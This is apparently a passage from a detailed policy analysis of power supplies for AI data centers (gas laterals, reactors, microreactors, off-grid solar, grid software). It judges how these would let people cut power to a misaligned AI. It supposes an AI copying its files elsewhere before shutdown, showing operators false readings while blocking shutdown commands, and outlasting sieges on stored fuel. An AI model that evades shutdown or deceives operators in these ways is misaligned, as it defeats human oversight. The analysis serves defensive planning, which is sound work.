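A fairly efficient turbine needs about 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) of heat from gas to make one kilowatt-hour, which means that it turns 38 percent of the heat into electricity. A site that draws 1 GW then needs

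$$9{,}000\ \frac{\text{Btu}}{\text{kWh}} \times 1{,}000{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 24\ \text{h} = 216\ \text{billion Btu a day}.$$

A cubic foot of pipeline gas contains roughly 1,037 Btu, so the site burns about 208 million cubic feet a day, or 8.7 million an hour.

The lateral line holds very little of this. A line 10 miles long and 2 feet across on the inside has a volume of about 166,000 cubic feet. At 800 pounds per square inch, it contains around 10 million cubic feet of gas, measured at ordinary pressure, a bit more than an hour's supply. But turbines need their fuel under pressure, so they can't use all of it. If they could run until the line fell to 500 pounds per square inch, they could use only about 4 million cubic feet, enough for half an hour.

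Liquefying natural gas shrinks it to about 1/600 of its volume, but a 1 GW site would still need about 2.5 million gallons of liquefied natural gas (LNG) a day, or 250 truckloads. Many turbines can also burn oil. The site would then need about 1.6 million gallons a day, about as much as if it ran on diesel generators. The times below assume that the site runs at full power and starts with full fuel stores.

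| What the site has | Amount | How long it lasts at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Usable gas in the lateral | 4 million cubic feet | Half an hour |
| The Memphis batteries | 2,800 megawatt-hours | Just under 3 hours |
| A large oil tank | 5 million gallons | About 3 days |
| An LNG tank like those some gas utilities keep for cold weather | 1 billion cubic feet of gas | Nearly 5 days |

A company could build more tanks, and an AI system could use far less power by running only its most important copies. At a tenth of full output, the LNG tank would last almost seven weeks. So a site with big tanks could outlast a short siege, but people in the area would know about the tanks, and refilling them would take many trucks.

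Closing the valve is still slower than cutting the power directly. Half an hour may be long enough for an AI system to copy its files elsewhere, so here too people would have to cut the network cables first.

### How gas and electricity failed together in Texas

Gas wells and processing plants need electricity, and many power plants need gas. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, failures in each system made the other worse.

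Around February 7, the cold began to freeze liquids in the equipment at the top of gas wells, which usually stands in the open without insulation. Producers shut some wells in advance to protect them. Icy roads kept crews from hauling away the water that comes up with the gas, and a well shuts down automatically when its water tank is full. Between February 8 and 17, gas production in the 48 contiguous states fell from 90.8 to 65.4 billion cubic feet a day. At the lowest point, production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was down by about 21 billion cubic feet a day, enough to supply 100 data centers of 1 GW each.

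Households were meanwhile burning more gas for heating. Power plants froze or ran short of fuel, and early on February 15, ERCOT began ordering blackouts. At one point its operators had nine minutes to prevent about 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. By that evening, they had ordered cuts of 20,000 MW.

Some of the blackouts hit the gas industry. Most of the production and processing facilities that the inquiry surveyed were not protected from the blackouts, because nobody had identified these facilities as critical. They lost power and delivered less gas, so gas-fired power plants had even less fuel and ERCOT had less electricity to distribute.

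This loop did occur, but it didn't start the crisis. FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations* (2021) attributes 43.3 percent of the decline in gas production to freezing temperatures and weather, and 21.5 percent (23.5 percent in the full inquiry) to facilities losing power. Some of those facilities lost power because of fallen lines, and the investigators couldn't determine how many lost it because of ordered blackouts. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel supply problems, 60 percent had already failed or cut their output by February 14, before ERCOT ordered any blackouts.

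1,045 generating units in Texas and neighboring states broke down, reduced their output or failed to start, many more than once. Freezing caused 44.2 percent of these failures, and fuel problems caused 31.4 percent. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days, and at least 210 people died.

A gas-fired data center without a grid connection can therefore still depend on the grid, because its gas suppliers may run on grid electricity. Paying for priority through firm contracts seems to reduce the risk of losing fuel but doesn't eliminate it. Of the gas units that had fuel supply outages, only 29 percent had firm contracts for both the gas and its transportation.

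The same dependence makes a regional blackout a bad way to stop an off-grid AI site, and far more harmful than closing the one lateral that supplies it. The blackout might reduce the gas supply to every power plant in the area before it affected the data center, which could have stored fuel or better contracts. After Denton, Texas, lost its gas supply during the storm, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

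### Waiting for turbines and mechanics

Companies can't leave the grid as fast as they would like because gas turbines are scarce. An Oak Ridge report puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). An executive at Mitsubishi Power, a turbine manufacturer, has warned that much new generating capacity may not be available until 2031, TechRadar's *Data center providers are turning to old jet engines* reports. Because of the shortage, companies are interested in second-hand aircraft engines, and Crusoe ordered 13 from ProEnergy in April 2026.

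Some buyers pay to take over another buyer's place in the queue. In September, Anthropic took over generator orders at a cost of around $3.4 billion, or about $2,000 per kilowatt, according to a Financial Times report cited in Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI* (2026).

Musk has said that casting the blades and vanes limits turbine production, and that SpaceX could bring turbines online up to 18 months sooner by casting its own. These parts sit in the hot gas and wear out, so an AI system that controlled a gas plant would still need a foundry to supply replacements. A shortage would probably delay repairs as well as new turbines.

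It would also need mechanics. Service schedules vary by model, but as a rough guide, a large industrial turbine needs:

- an inspection of the parts around the flame after about 8,000 hours of running, or 11 months
- work on the blades and vanes in the hot section after about 24,000 hours, or a little under three years
- a complete overhaul after about 48,000 hours, or five and a half years.

Operators often leave the larger maintenance jobs to crews from the manufacturer or a specialist contractor, who travel from plant to plant with their own tools. Converted jet engines are easier to service on site, because a crew can lift out a worn engine, put in a spare within a few days and send the old one to a workshop. The site then needs fewer experts but depends on the workshop.

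Piston engines need less specialized maintenance but much more of it. If each engine at the Frontier campus needed new oil or spark plugs every 2,000 hours, the crew would have to service about seven engines a day. People would have to do this work even if software could run the controls unattended.

A turbine can keep running after a missed service, though the risk of a cracked blade gradually rises. A plant with spare turbines can lose several before it has to switch off any chips. If every turbine specialist in the world went on strike, a well-stocked plant could probably run for many months, perhaps for years at reduced output, so a strike would take effect far too slowly to help in an emergency.

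### Who would close the valve

An on-site gas plant removes the grid operator's ability to cut off a data center's power only if it can power the whole site. The plant at Abilene can't do that yet. SpaceX has proposed a $24 billion data center and gas plant near Brownsville, Texas, that wouldn't rely on the grid at all. The gas supplier could be the only outside company able to stop that site remotely.

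Closing the supplier's valve takes effect within hours, can be limited to one site, and cuts off gas that an AI system can't easily replace. But the arrangements for using the valve are weak. SB 6, the Texas law on cutting off large electricity users, contains no comparable instructions for pipeline companies that supply gas to data centers. A pipeline controller who got a call saying that a customer's AI was out of control would have no procedure to follow and no way to check the claim, and would reasonably suspect a hoax.

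Governments could fix much of this cheaply by deciding, before any emergency, who may order a data center's gas shut off and how the pipeline company should verify the order. The company would also need to know about the site's grid connection, batteries and stored fuel, since closing the valve at Colossus 2 might now do little more than shift the load to TVA.

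## Nuclear reactors beside data centers

Of the power plants that need fuel, a nuclear reactor is the hardest to starve. A US power reactor runs for 18 to 24 months on the fuel already inside it. A reactor that delivers 1 GW of electricity makes about 3 GW of heat, and each tonne of its uranium yields roughly 50 gigawatt-days of heat before the operators replace it. A year's supply is therefore

$$\frac{3\ \text{GW} \times 365\ \text{days}}{50\ \text{gigawatt-days per tonne}} \approx 22\ \text{tonnes}.$$

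A few trucks can deliver a load of reactor fuel, whereas a gas plant of the same size needs a constant supply by pipeline. If every uranium supplier refused to serve a data center's reactor, the chips might run unaffected for more than a year. But today's reactors need much more than fuel.

### What a large reactor needs

Susquehanna, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania with a capacity of about 2.5 GW, employs more than 900 people, according to BIC Magazine's *Talen Energy expands nuclear energy relationship with Amazon*. Constellation and Amazon say that Calvert Cliffs, a 1.79 GW plant in Maryland, employs more than 800.

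Some of these people must be there at all hours. While a single-reactor plant is running, federal rules require at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each of them individually. With five crews to cover nights, leave and training, the plant needs at least 20 license holders. If they walked out, nobody else could legally run the reactor, and training replacements takes well over a year. Each refueling often brings in 1,000 or more contractors for about a month to replace roughly a third of the fuel and do repairs that require a shutdown.

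A reactor also needs electricity from outside to run the pumps that cool its fuel, which keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. Each Susquehanna reactor makes nearly 4,000 MW of heat at full power and about 6 percent of that, or 240 MW, just after a shutdown. Without the pumps, the fuel will melt, as it did at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, after an earthquake cut the grid lines and a tsunami flooded the backup generators.

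US plants therefore have two independent connections to the grid. If a plant loses both, its license typically gives the operators 24 hours to restore one before they must start shutting down. Most reactors would stop much sooner, because a generator that suddenly loses the grid has nowhere to send its power, and automatic systems usually shut down the turbine and reactor within seconds. Diesel generators, typically with about a week's fuel, then run the cooling pumps, but they are far too small to power a large data center.

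In the blackout of August 2003, nine US reactors shut down automatically, while four in Ontario disconnected from the grid but kept running at reduced power. Existing US plants generally aren't designed or licensed to do this, so a data center beside one can't count on it for power when the grid fails.

A 1 GW plant with ordinary cooling towers also evaporates roughly 16 million gallons of water a day, so it has to be near a river, a lake or the sea.

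A reactor's owner needs the government's permission for nearly everything. Constellation, the power company that wants to restart Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, had to get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) just to store new fuel there, according to The National's *Nuclear reactor fuel decision pushes Three Mile Island restart forward* (2026). The NRC can also order a running plant to stop. In 1987, it shut down both reactors at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and neither ran again for about two years. The agency keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant who may go almost anywhere in it unannounced, and private gas plants have no equivalent oversight.

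### Direct connection and the federal rulings

Most companies that buy nuclear power for their data centers draw electricity from the grid, not directly from the reactor. The reactor supplies the grid, and the contract sets out who pays whom. The utility can still disconnect the data center. With a direct connection, a line runs from the power plant's side of the meter to the data center.

Amazon's campus beside Susquehanna started with a direct connection to the plant. In March 2024, Talen Energy, which runs the plant, sold Amazon the campus and agreed to supply up to 960 MW. The plant's grid agreement allowed only 300 MW of load, so PJM, the grid operator, asked FERC to approve 480 MW. Two utility companies objected that the campus would still benefit from the grid without paying its share, and that other customers might have to cover up to $140 million a year. In November 2024, FERC rejected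 the increase by two votes to one, finding that PJM hadn't justified the special terms. The ruling left the 300 MW arrangement in place and didn't ban direct connections.

In December 2025, FERC found PJM's existing rules unjust and unreasonable, ordered clearer ones, and told PJM to offer new kinds of service to users that can limit how much power they take from the grid. A 1,000 MW data center could, for example, reserve 200 MW from the grid and take the rest from the reactor next door. If the reactor stopped, the data center would have to drop to 200 MW or use its own backup. The order makes direct connections easier to arrange, but the reactor and the data center would normally both stay connected to the grid.

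By then, Talen and Amazon had already chosen grid delivery. Under their June 2025 contract, Talen will supply 1,920 MW through 2042, reaching the full amount by 2032. BIC Magazine reports that they planned to switch the campus to grid delivery through the local utility, PPL, during a refueling outage in spring 2026. After the switch, PPL can cut the campus's outside supply without shutting down the reactor.

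### The main deals in late 2026

Microsoft's deal for Three Mile Island Unit 1, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, also relies on the grid. The reactor closed in 2019 and stands next to the one that partly melted down in 1979. According to The Daily Upside's *Regulator Helps Constellation Energy Fast-Track Three Mile Island Revival*, Microsoft will buy all of the reactor's 835 MW for 20 years, for data centers as far away as Chicago and northern Virginia.

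Constellation hopes to restart Crane in 2027. Earlier projections put the restart in 2031, but FERC let the company transfer 760 MW of grid connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). The NRC finished its environmental review in September, World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports, but the restart also depends on the agency's safety review. Owners want to restart two other closed reactors, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa. The three reactors have a combined capacity of 2.25 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*.

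Constellation made two more large deals in the autumn, one with Amazon and one with Google. Constellation and Amazon say that all of Calvert Cliffs' electricity will keep flowing to the grid. Google and Constellation agreed on upgrades at 11 reactors and signed a separate contract for power from Constellation's existing plants. The first upgrade should be ready by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B*.

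| Buyer and source | Capacity | Timing | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Susquehanna | 1,920 MW | Full amount by 2032 | Grid, replacing a direct connection |
| Microsoft, Crane | 835 MW | Restart planned for 2027 | Grid |
| Amazon, Calvert Cliffs | 690 MW, of which 190 MW is new | New capacity in 2030–2032 | Grid |
| Google, upgrades at 11 reactors | 890 MW, all new | 2028–2032 | Grid |
| Google, existing Constellation plants | 2,700 MW, none of it new | 15-year contract | Grid |

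The agreements for small reactors cover more planned capacity, but the reactors would start running much later. X-energy, a Maryland company, has designed an 80 MW reactor that it would install in groups of four to twelve, producing up to 960 MW per group. It plans to build at least 5 GW with Amazon by 2039. It has also signed a letter of intent with Talen to study three or more four-reactor plants, which doesn't commit either company to build them. In January 2026, Meta announced agreements with TerraPower for up to eight reactors and with Oklo for a 1.2 GW campus in Ohio. Google agreed in 2024 to buy 500 MW from Kairos Power by 2035. None of these four reactor companies had a commercial power plant running in late 2026.

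### Reactors designed to run without a crew

Microreactors, which generate about 20 MW or less, could change both checks much more. Developers want to build them in factories, ship them nearly complete and monitor many from one control center. They have a strong financial reason to avoid having staff on site. Susquehanna has about one employee for every 3 MW, whereas Radiant's Kaleidos would have 20 licensed operators for 1 MW if it needed as many as a large reactor.

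A 1 MW reactor is small enough to cool after shutdown without pumps or a river. It gives off perhaps 200 kW of heat at first, which can escape through its walls into the air. Radiant wants Kaleidos to run for about five years on one load of fuel, and Westinghouse is aiming for eight years or more with its 5 MW eVinci. Aalo Atomics plans a 50 MW plant of five reactors designed for data centers.

The NRC has begun to adapt its rules. A new set of licensing rules called Part 53 took effect on April 29, 2026, according to a presentation by the industry's trade association (Nuclear Energy Institute, 2026). At reactors that stay safe without human action, the rules allow "generally licensed" operators, who complete their company's own training and don't need individual licenses from the NRC.

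A second set of rules, Part 57, would go further. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposed it in May, and a presidential order set a deadline of November 23 for the final version. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a reactor would qualify only if it contained no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear material and no accident could expose someone at the site boundary to more than 1 rem of radiation. One rem is about three times the average annual dose from natural background radiation.

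The proposal replaces the fixed number of operators per shift with a staffing plan that the NRC must approve. The company could run the reactor from a remote control station, and the reactor could adjust its own output in response to outside signals, which existing rules don't permit. Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, concludes in the commentary *Part 57* that a site could have no staff if the agency agreed, and no resident inspectors either.

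Some human control would remain. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would require that operators be able to shut the reactor down immediately by hand, and its inspectors would keep the right to enter the site. At an unstaffed site that uses more highly enriched fuel, the company would have to take a physical inventory of the fuel at least every six months.

Nobody has yet shown that a microreactor can run unattended for years. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules* noted in spring 2026 that no commercial microreactor was operating anywhere. Later that year, Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* counted seven new American designs that had achieved criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction. These were physics tests, and the private developers in the federal pilot programs ran theirs under Department of Energy authorization, without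 a Nuclear Regulatory Commission license. One of these developers, Antares Nuclear, has already dismantled its reactor to make room for a successor.

Military bases may be the first customers. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that in August the US Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and run microreactors. Three of Radiant's Kaleidos units are under consideration for Fort Benning, Georgia. But as of November 23, the NRC hadn't granted the license Radiant needs to handle fuel at its planned factory in Tennessee, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

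### How far nuclear power weakens the two checks

Today's nuclear deals hardly weaken people's power to disconnect an AI system, because the electricity comes over the grid and the utility still controls the breakers. Even a data center connected directly to a reactor would be fairly easy to disconnect. The plant's staff could open the breaker on its line or, as a last resort, press a button that inserts the reactor's control rods within seconds. The utility could also disconnect the whole plant from the grid, but that would probably shut down the reactor, deprive other customers of a gigawatt or more and leave the plant's cooling pumps running on diesel generators. In all these cases, the data center would still have its own backup power.

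Large reactors make an AI system more dependent on skilled people and less dependent on fuel deliveries. A strike by gas turbine mechanics might take months to have any effect, whereas a walkout by a few dozen licensed operators would force a shutdown almost at once. That shutdown depends on someone enforcing the licensing law, though. An AI system that already controlled the government could ignore the law and put less qualified people in the control room, but it would still need people who understood the plant.

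Microreactors would weaken both checks if they worked as developers hope. Fifty 20 MW units, plus some spares, could run a 1 GW data center with no grid connection or pipeline, so the utility and the gas supplier would have nothing to shut off. Only the site and the reactor company could then cut the power, though the NRC could order them to do so. An operator in a distant control center would have to send the shutdown command over a data link, and a capable AI system might block the command while showing the operator false readings. A switch at the site that works without the network would be a cheap safeguard if somebody could get to it.

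The AI system would also depend less on human upkeep, but it would still need some. It might need no new fuel for five or eight years, though turbines, pumps and electronics could easily fail sooner. Once the fuel ran out, it would need a factory, enriched uranium and a way to move radioactive machinery. Still, several years without deliveries could give it time to build machines that replace human workers. Antares plans to run its next reactor at full electrical power for six months in 2027, presumably with many engineers on hand.

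## Off-grid solar and batteries

A data center that runs entirely on its own solar panels and batteries needs no fuel, so no fuel supplier can stop it. Closing a pipeline valve stops a gas-fired site within hours, and a reactor needs new fuel after 18 to 24 months. Wind, hydroelectric and geothermal plants don't need fuel deliveries either, but they suit fewer places and depend on large rotating machines. Solar panels have no moving parts unless their mounts turn to follow the sun.

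### Sizing a 100 MW site

A constant load of 100 MW uses 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. Over a year, nights included, panels in a sunny place average about 25 percent of their maximum output, a share that engineers call the capacity factor. The site therefore needs at least

$$\frac{2{,}400\ \text{MWh}}{24\ \text{h} \times 0.25} = 400\ \text{MW}$$

of panels. In winter, the panels may carry the load for only eight hours a day, and batteries have to cover the other 16:

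$$100\ \text{MW} \times 16\ \text{h} = 1{,}600\ \text{MWh}.$$

Both numbers are minimums. The energy research group Ember estimates that batteries return about 90 percent of the electricity that goes into them (pv magazine, *Analysis finds "anytime electricity" from solar available as battery costs plummet*, 2025). Making up for that loss raises the required panel capacity to about 430 MW, and winter and cloudy weather raise it further.

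Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* models a constant supply of 1 GW from 6 GW of panels and 17 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries. ESS News' *Masdar, EWEC break ground on 1 GW baseload solar-plus-storage project* (2025) reports that a project in Abu Dhabi with the same target will have 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries. Scaled down to 100 MW, these designs would need 520 to 600 MW of panels and 1,700 to 1,900 MWh of batteries. The panel capacity needed also depends a lot on location. In *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, Vernon calculates that a 100 MW data center that gets 1 percent of its electricity from generators would need 526 MW of panels in Yuma, Arizona, but 851 MW in San Antonio, Texas.

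The panels take up a lot of land. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) describes a 500 MW site with about 5 million panels on 19.7 square miles, slightly less than the area of Manhattan. At the same ratio, a 100 MW site would need about a million panels on about 4 square miles, while its batteries would fit on about 15 acres.

### The Baranko report

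Reinhardt credits Kyle Baranko and four colleagues with popularizing the idea in their December 2024 report, *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*. They worked for the payment company Stripe, the energy developer Scale Microgrids, and Paces, which helps developers find sites. They proposed off-grid microgrids, small private power systems that combine solar panels, batteries and gas generators.

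Their simulation, which they published as offgridai's *cost-calculator* (2024), starts with weather data for a location and works out how much power the panels would produce in each hour of the year. When the panels produce more than the data center needs, the surplus charges the batteries. When they produce less, the batteries discharge, and the generators start if the batteries can't meet the demand. The program then calculates the levelized cost, which is the average cost of each MWh over the system's life. The team ran it for many combinations of equipment, changing the sizes in steps of 50 MW, to find what each share of solar would cost. Heatmap gives the main results:

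| Power supply | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|
| Off-grid gas turbines only | $86 |
| 44% solar, the rest gas | $93 |
| 90% solar, the rest gas | $109 |
| Restarted Three Mile Island reactor, for comparison | $130 |

At 90 percent solar, the extra cost over gas is $23 per MWh, or about $20 million a year for a 100 MW site. By Thomas's estimate of AI revenue, such a site would earn $1.0–1.2 billion a year, so the extra cost is about 2 percent of revenue. Avoiding a short wait for power could easily be worth that much. Baranko and colleagues say in *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, published in North American Clean Energy, that a well-planned microgrid could be running in 12 to 18 months, while a new gas plant would take at least three years.

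The gas generators in these designs can supply 125 percent of the load, enough to run the whole site. They also leave the pipeline company with some control. If it closed the valve, the site with 44 percent solar would lose more than half its yearly energy, while the site with 90 percent solar would lose a tenth and could still run its chips normally through most sunny weather.

The team found room in the US Southwest, mainly in West Texas, for 1,200 GW of data centers with this kind of supply. That is at least four times the 30–300 GW that analysts expected AI to need by 2030. pv magazine's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024) adds that 95 percent of the parcels are private land. The search covered only land near gas pipelines, but the report says that with diesel backup instead, "you can build almost anywhere with good sun."

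### What has changed since 2024

Over the past decade, prices fell by an average of 14 percent a year for solar equipment and 20 percent a year for batteries, according to Woodwell's *Crucial industries could be uncompetitive without renewable power* (2026). Ember estimates that solar and batteries alone could meet 97 percent of a constant demand in Las Vegas for $104 per MWh, 22 percent less than a year earlier. That is slightly below the Baranko report's price for meeting 90 percent of demand.

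US trade and tax policy makes solar and batteries more expensive for American buyers. The tariff on Chinese grid batteries rose from 7.5 to 25 percent at the start of 2026, and solar farms that began construction after July 4, 2026 lose a federal tax credit unless they are running by the end of 2027. S&P Global (2026) estimated that powering a 627 MW data center in West Texas for 20 years would cost roughly $2.9 billion with a combined-cycle gas plant and $6.2 billion with solar and batteries. A company that can get gas turbines therefore has little financial reason to choose solar, unless it expects gas prices to rise sharply.

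The Abu Dhabi project will test whether the design works at full scale. Its developers plan to finish it in 2027, and in May 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Sungrow (2026) announced a contract to supply 7.5 GWh of the batteries. But the customer is a utility, so the project won't show whether the design can power a data center with no grid connection.

### Why the last few percent cost the most

Volts reports that, in Ember's model, Las Vegas could get 60 percent of its power from solar and batteries for $65 per MWh. Raising that to 97 percent increases the average cost to $104, so each additional MWh costs far more than the average:

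$$\frac{0.97 \times 104 - 0.60 \times 65}{0.97 - 0.60} \approx \$167.$$

The extra equipment is expensive because it sits idle most of the time. With 600 MW of panels, a 100 MW site produces about 3,600 MWh on an average day. Under thick cloud it might produce a fifth of that, 720 MWh, leaving it about 1,700 MWh short. A full set of batteries covers one such day. The site would need three times as many batteries to get through three cloudy days in a row, and two-thirds of them would sit unused for most of the year.

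Ember puts the cost of storage at $65 per MWh for batteries that discharge about once a day. A battery that cost the same to build but discharged only five days a year would cost 73 times as much per MWh, or roughly $4,700. An AI data center earns about $1,140–1,370 per MWh, so leaving the chips idle on those days would be cheaper. The battery would have to discharge about 20 days a year to pay for itself.

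The winter shortfall lasts even longer. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) proposes using hydrogen to cover it. Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, has agreed to buy 12 GWh of iron-air batteries, which are bulky and inefficient but can discharge for about 100 hours. In cloudier places, a few extra batteries would not close the gap. Ember's 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of storage would meet only 62 percent of a constant 1 GW demand in Birmingham, England.

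An operator can avoid much of this expense by accepting less computing in bad weather. It could slow the chips, switch some off, or save a training run and resume it when the sun returns. In Las Vegas, a site without generators would lose about 3 percent of its yearly energy, equivalent to 11 days. A commercial service that promises to be up 99.999 percent of the time can be down for only five minutes a year. Zeke Hausfather, who co-wrote the Baranko report, told Heatmap that the team had modeled a data center that runs 90 percent of the time, but he thought the idea was "a little too heretical for anyone today."

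A misaligned AI running its own site would have no customers to lose, so it could be fully independent for less money than a company selling a reliable service. But anyone with a weather forecast would know when its batteries were likely to be low.

A company that can't tolerate pauses could still do without regular fuel deliveries. Supplying the missing 3 percent at a 100 MW site takes about 26,000 MWh a year, or 1.75 million gallons of diesel. A 5-million-gallon tank could supply that for nearly three years if the fuel didn't spoil.

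### Sites that run on solar today

The best working example is in Sparks, Nevada, where Crusoe runs AI chips on the campus of the battery recycler Redwood Materials. The site opened in June 2025 as a 1 MW demonstration, with 20 acres of panels and 63 MWh of used electric-car batteries, according to Latitude Media. Redwood Materials says construction took just under four months. Crusoe (2026) reports that the system was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, which implies about 40 hours of downtime.

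Crusoe called the site off-grid at its launch, but the site now uses the grid as backup. In March 2026 the company announced that it was expanding from four container-sized data centers to 24 on the same power system. Full batteries would last more than two and a half days at 1 MW, but just over three hours at 20 MW, the size a Crusoe executive gave for the expansion. Unless the company adds many more panels, the larger site will depend heavily on the grid.

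At Tonopah, also in Nevada, the cryptocurrency company TeslaWatt has run computers with no grid connection since February 2025. pv magazine's *Inside the massive private power grids fueling the U.S. data center boom* (2026) describes the equipment as separate cabinets, each with 215 kWh of batteries, 56 kW of panels and five inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current. The first 10 MWh of batteries would fill about 47 cabinets, which could supply perhaps 650 kW around the clock. The supplier's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the equipment, said there had been no problems in the first year.

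Larger off-grid projects use solar mostly as a supplement. GW Ranch in Texas has permits for 7.65 GW of power, including up to 750 MW of solar. At a 25 percent capacity factor, those panels would average about 190 MW, or 2.5 percent of the total.

Reinhardt wrote in August 2025 that he knew of no data center using the full off-grid design, and that reliable software to run one at scale didn't exist. He suggested proving the idea with cryptocurrency computers first, then with 1 MW of AI computing for several months, then 10 MW and 100 MW. The two Nevada sites roughly match his first two steps.

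### Upkeep and decline

Solar equipment needs less attention than a turbine, but parts still fail. Inverters usually cause the most trouble, and owners often expect to replace them after 10 to 15 years. A site can do without some of them because AI chips run on direct current. *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers* finds that microgrids using direct current throughout cost 17 percent less on average, partly because they have no inverters. These microgrids still need other converters, which can also fail.

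Solar panels typically lose 0.5 to 1 percent of their output each year. In a dry desert, dust can cut output by several percent a month until rain or cleaning removes it, and robots already do the cleaning at some solar farms. Batteries lose capacity as they age, even if nothing breaks. Ember assumes a design life of 20 years for new batteries, and Redwood monitors its used packs and replaces the worst ones.

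Fire is rarer but can destroy a lot at once. In January 2025, a fire at Moss Landing, California, burned much of a building that housed a 300 MW battery system. Newer sites usually put batteries in separate outdoor containers, so a fire in one is less likely to reach the next.

A rough estimate shows how a 100 MW site might decline if nobody repaired or cleaned anything. The failure rates are assumed, not measured at an abandoned plant. The site starts with 600 MW of panels and 1,700 MWh of batteries. Dust cuts output by a constant 10 percent, the panels lose 0.7 percent a year, and 5 percent of the remaining inverters fail each year. The batteries lose 4.5 percent of their remaining capacity each year to aging and faults.

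| Years without repairs | Solar output on an average day | Battery capacity | Constant load the site could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,100 MWh | 1,620 MWh | 100 MW |
| 5 | 2,400 MWh | 1,350 MWh | 84 MW |
| 10 | 1,800 MWh | 1,070 MWh | 67 MW |
| 20 | 1,000 MWh | 680 MWh | 39 MW |

The 20-year figure is probably too high, since old inverters fail faster than new ones. The estimate also assumes that parts fail one at a time. In 2021, a fault near Odessa, Texas, caused solar plants over a wide area to cut their output by about 1,100 MW almost at once, because many inverters had protective settings that reacted in similar ways. A failure like that, or a broken cooling system, could shut down an isolated site on the first day. But if the shared equipment held up, the power supply could easily outlast the chips, which AI Impacts expects to wear out in five to seven years. Even with dead batteries,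 the panels could run some chips in daylight.

### Who could still cut the power

No utility or gas company could cut off a fully solar site. A siege wouldn't exhaust its energy supply, and a strike by maintenance workers might not affect it for years. The inverter manufacturer could keep some control, because many inverters connect to their manufacturer over the internet. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a message that they were not approved for use there. A worried operator could disconnect the inverters from the internet.

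People who can get into the site can still stop the chips quickly by opening the breakers between the power system and the computers. The chips will stop within minutes, once any batteries inside the building run down. People would have to cut the power at those breakers, because the panels keep producing in daylight and a site built from cabinets like Tonopah's would have around 10,000 cabinets at 100 MW. Attacking the panels would be slow, since destroying 100,000 of them would remove only a tenth of the output. However, a square site of 4 square miles has an eight-mile boundary, which is hard to guard.

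A site that big is also easy to see from above, like the xAI batteries Canary Media counted in Memphis. But a satellite image of panels doesn't show where their electricity goes, and a data center could sit beside what looks like an ordinary solar farm. Very small systems don't stand out. *We built a solar data center on a farm*, by benbyfax, describes a gaming graphics card that ran open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and needed only six panels most of the time.

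## AI software in grid dispatch, power plants and data center controls

Control room staff operate most of the grid's important breakers remotely through software. Software also sets the output of power plants and runs the pumps that cool the chips in data centers. If a misaligned AI controlled that software, people could be unable to control this equipment remotely, even if they owned every power plant. How likely this is depends on which jobs utilities and data center operators give to AI, and it matters much less if people can still do those jobs by hand.

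### How a grid runs

Grid operators start with forecasts. A day ahead, they estimate the demand in each hour and how much wind and solar power to expect, and a program picks the plants that should be ready. During the day, another program recalculates every plant's output, in Texas about every five minutes. It looks for the cheapest mix that meets demand without overloading a line:

$$\min \sum_i c_i P_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i P_i = D \quad \text{and} \quad |F_\ell| \le F_\ell^{\max}.$$

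Here $P_i$ is the output of plant $i$, $c_i$ is its cost per megawatt-hour, $D$ is total demand, $F_\ell$ is the flow on line $\ell$, and $F_\ell^{\max}$ is the most that line can safely carry. Suppose a city needs 1,000 MW. A cheap plant can produce 900 MW at $20 per MWh, but the line from it can carry only 700 MW. The program takes 700 MW from the cheap plant and the other 300 MW from a $50-per-MWh plant in the city.

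Demand never matches the plan exactly. If generation falls short, the generators slow down slightly and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 60 hertz. Devices called governors respond within seconds by letting more steam, gas or water into the turbines. A central computer then sends the plants small corrections every few seconds to restore the frequency.

Protective relays guard equipment by measuring current, voltage or frequency and tripping a breaker if the reading is dangerous, often within a tenth of a second. Some relays disconnect customers when the frequency falls too far, starting at 59.3 hertz in Texas.

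Automatic control of power equipment does not require modern AI. James Watt fitted governors to steam engines in the 1780s, utilities had protective relays by the early twentieth century, and computers have helped set the output of power plants since the 1960s.

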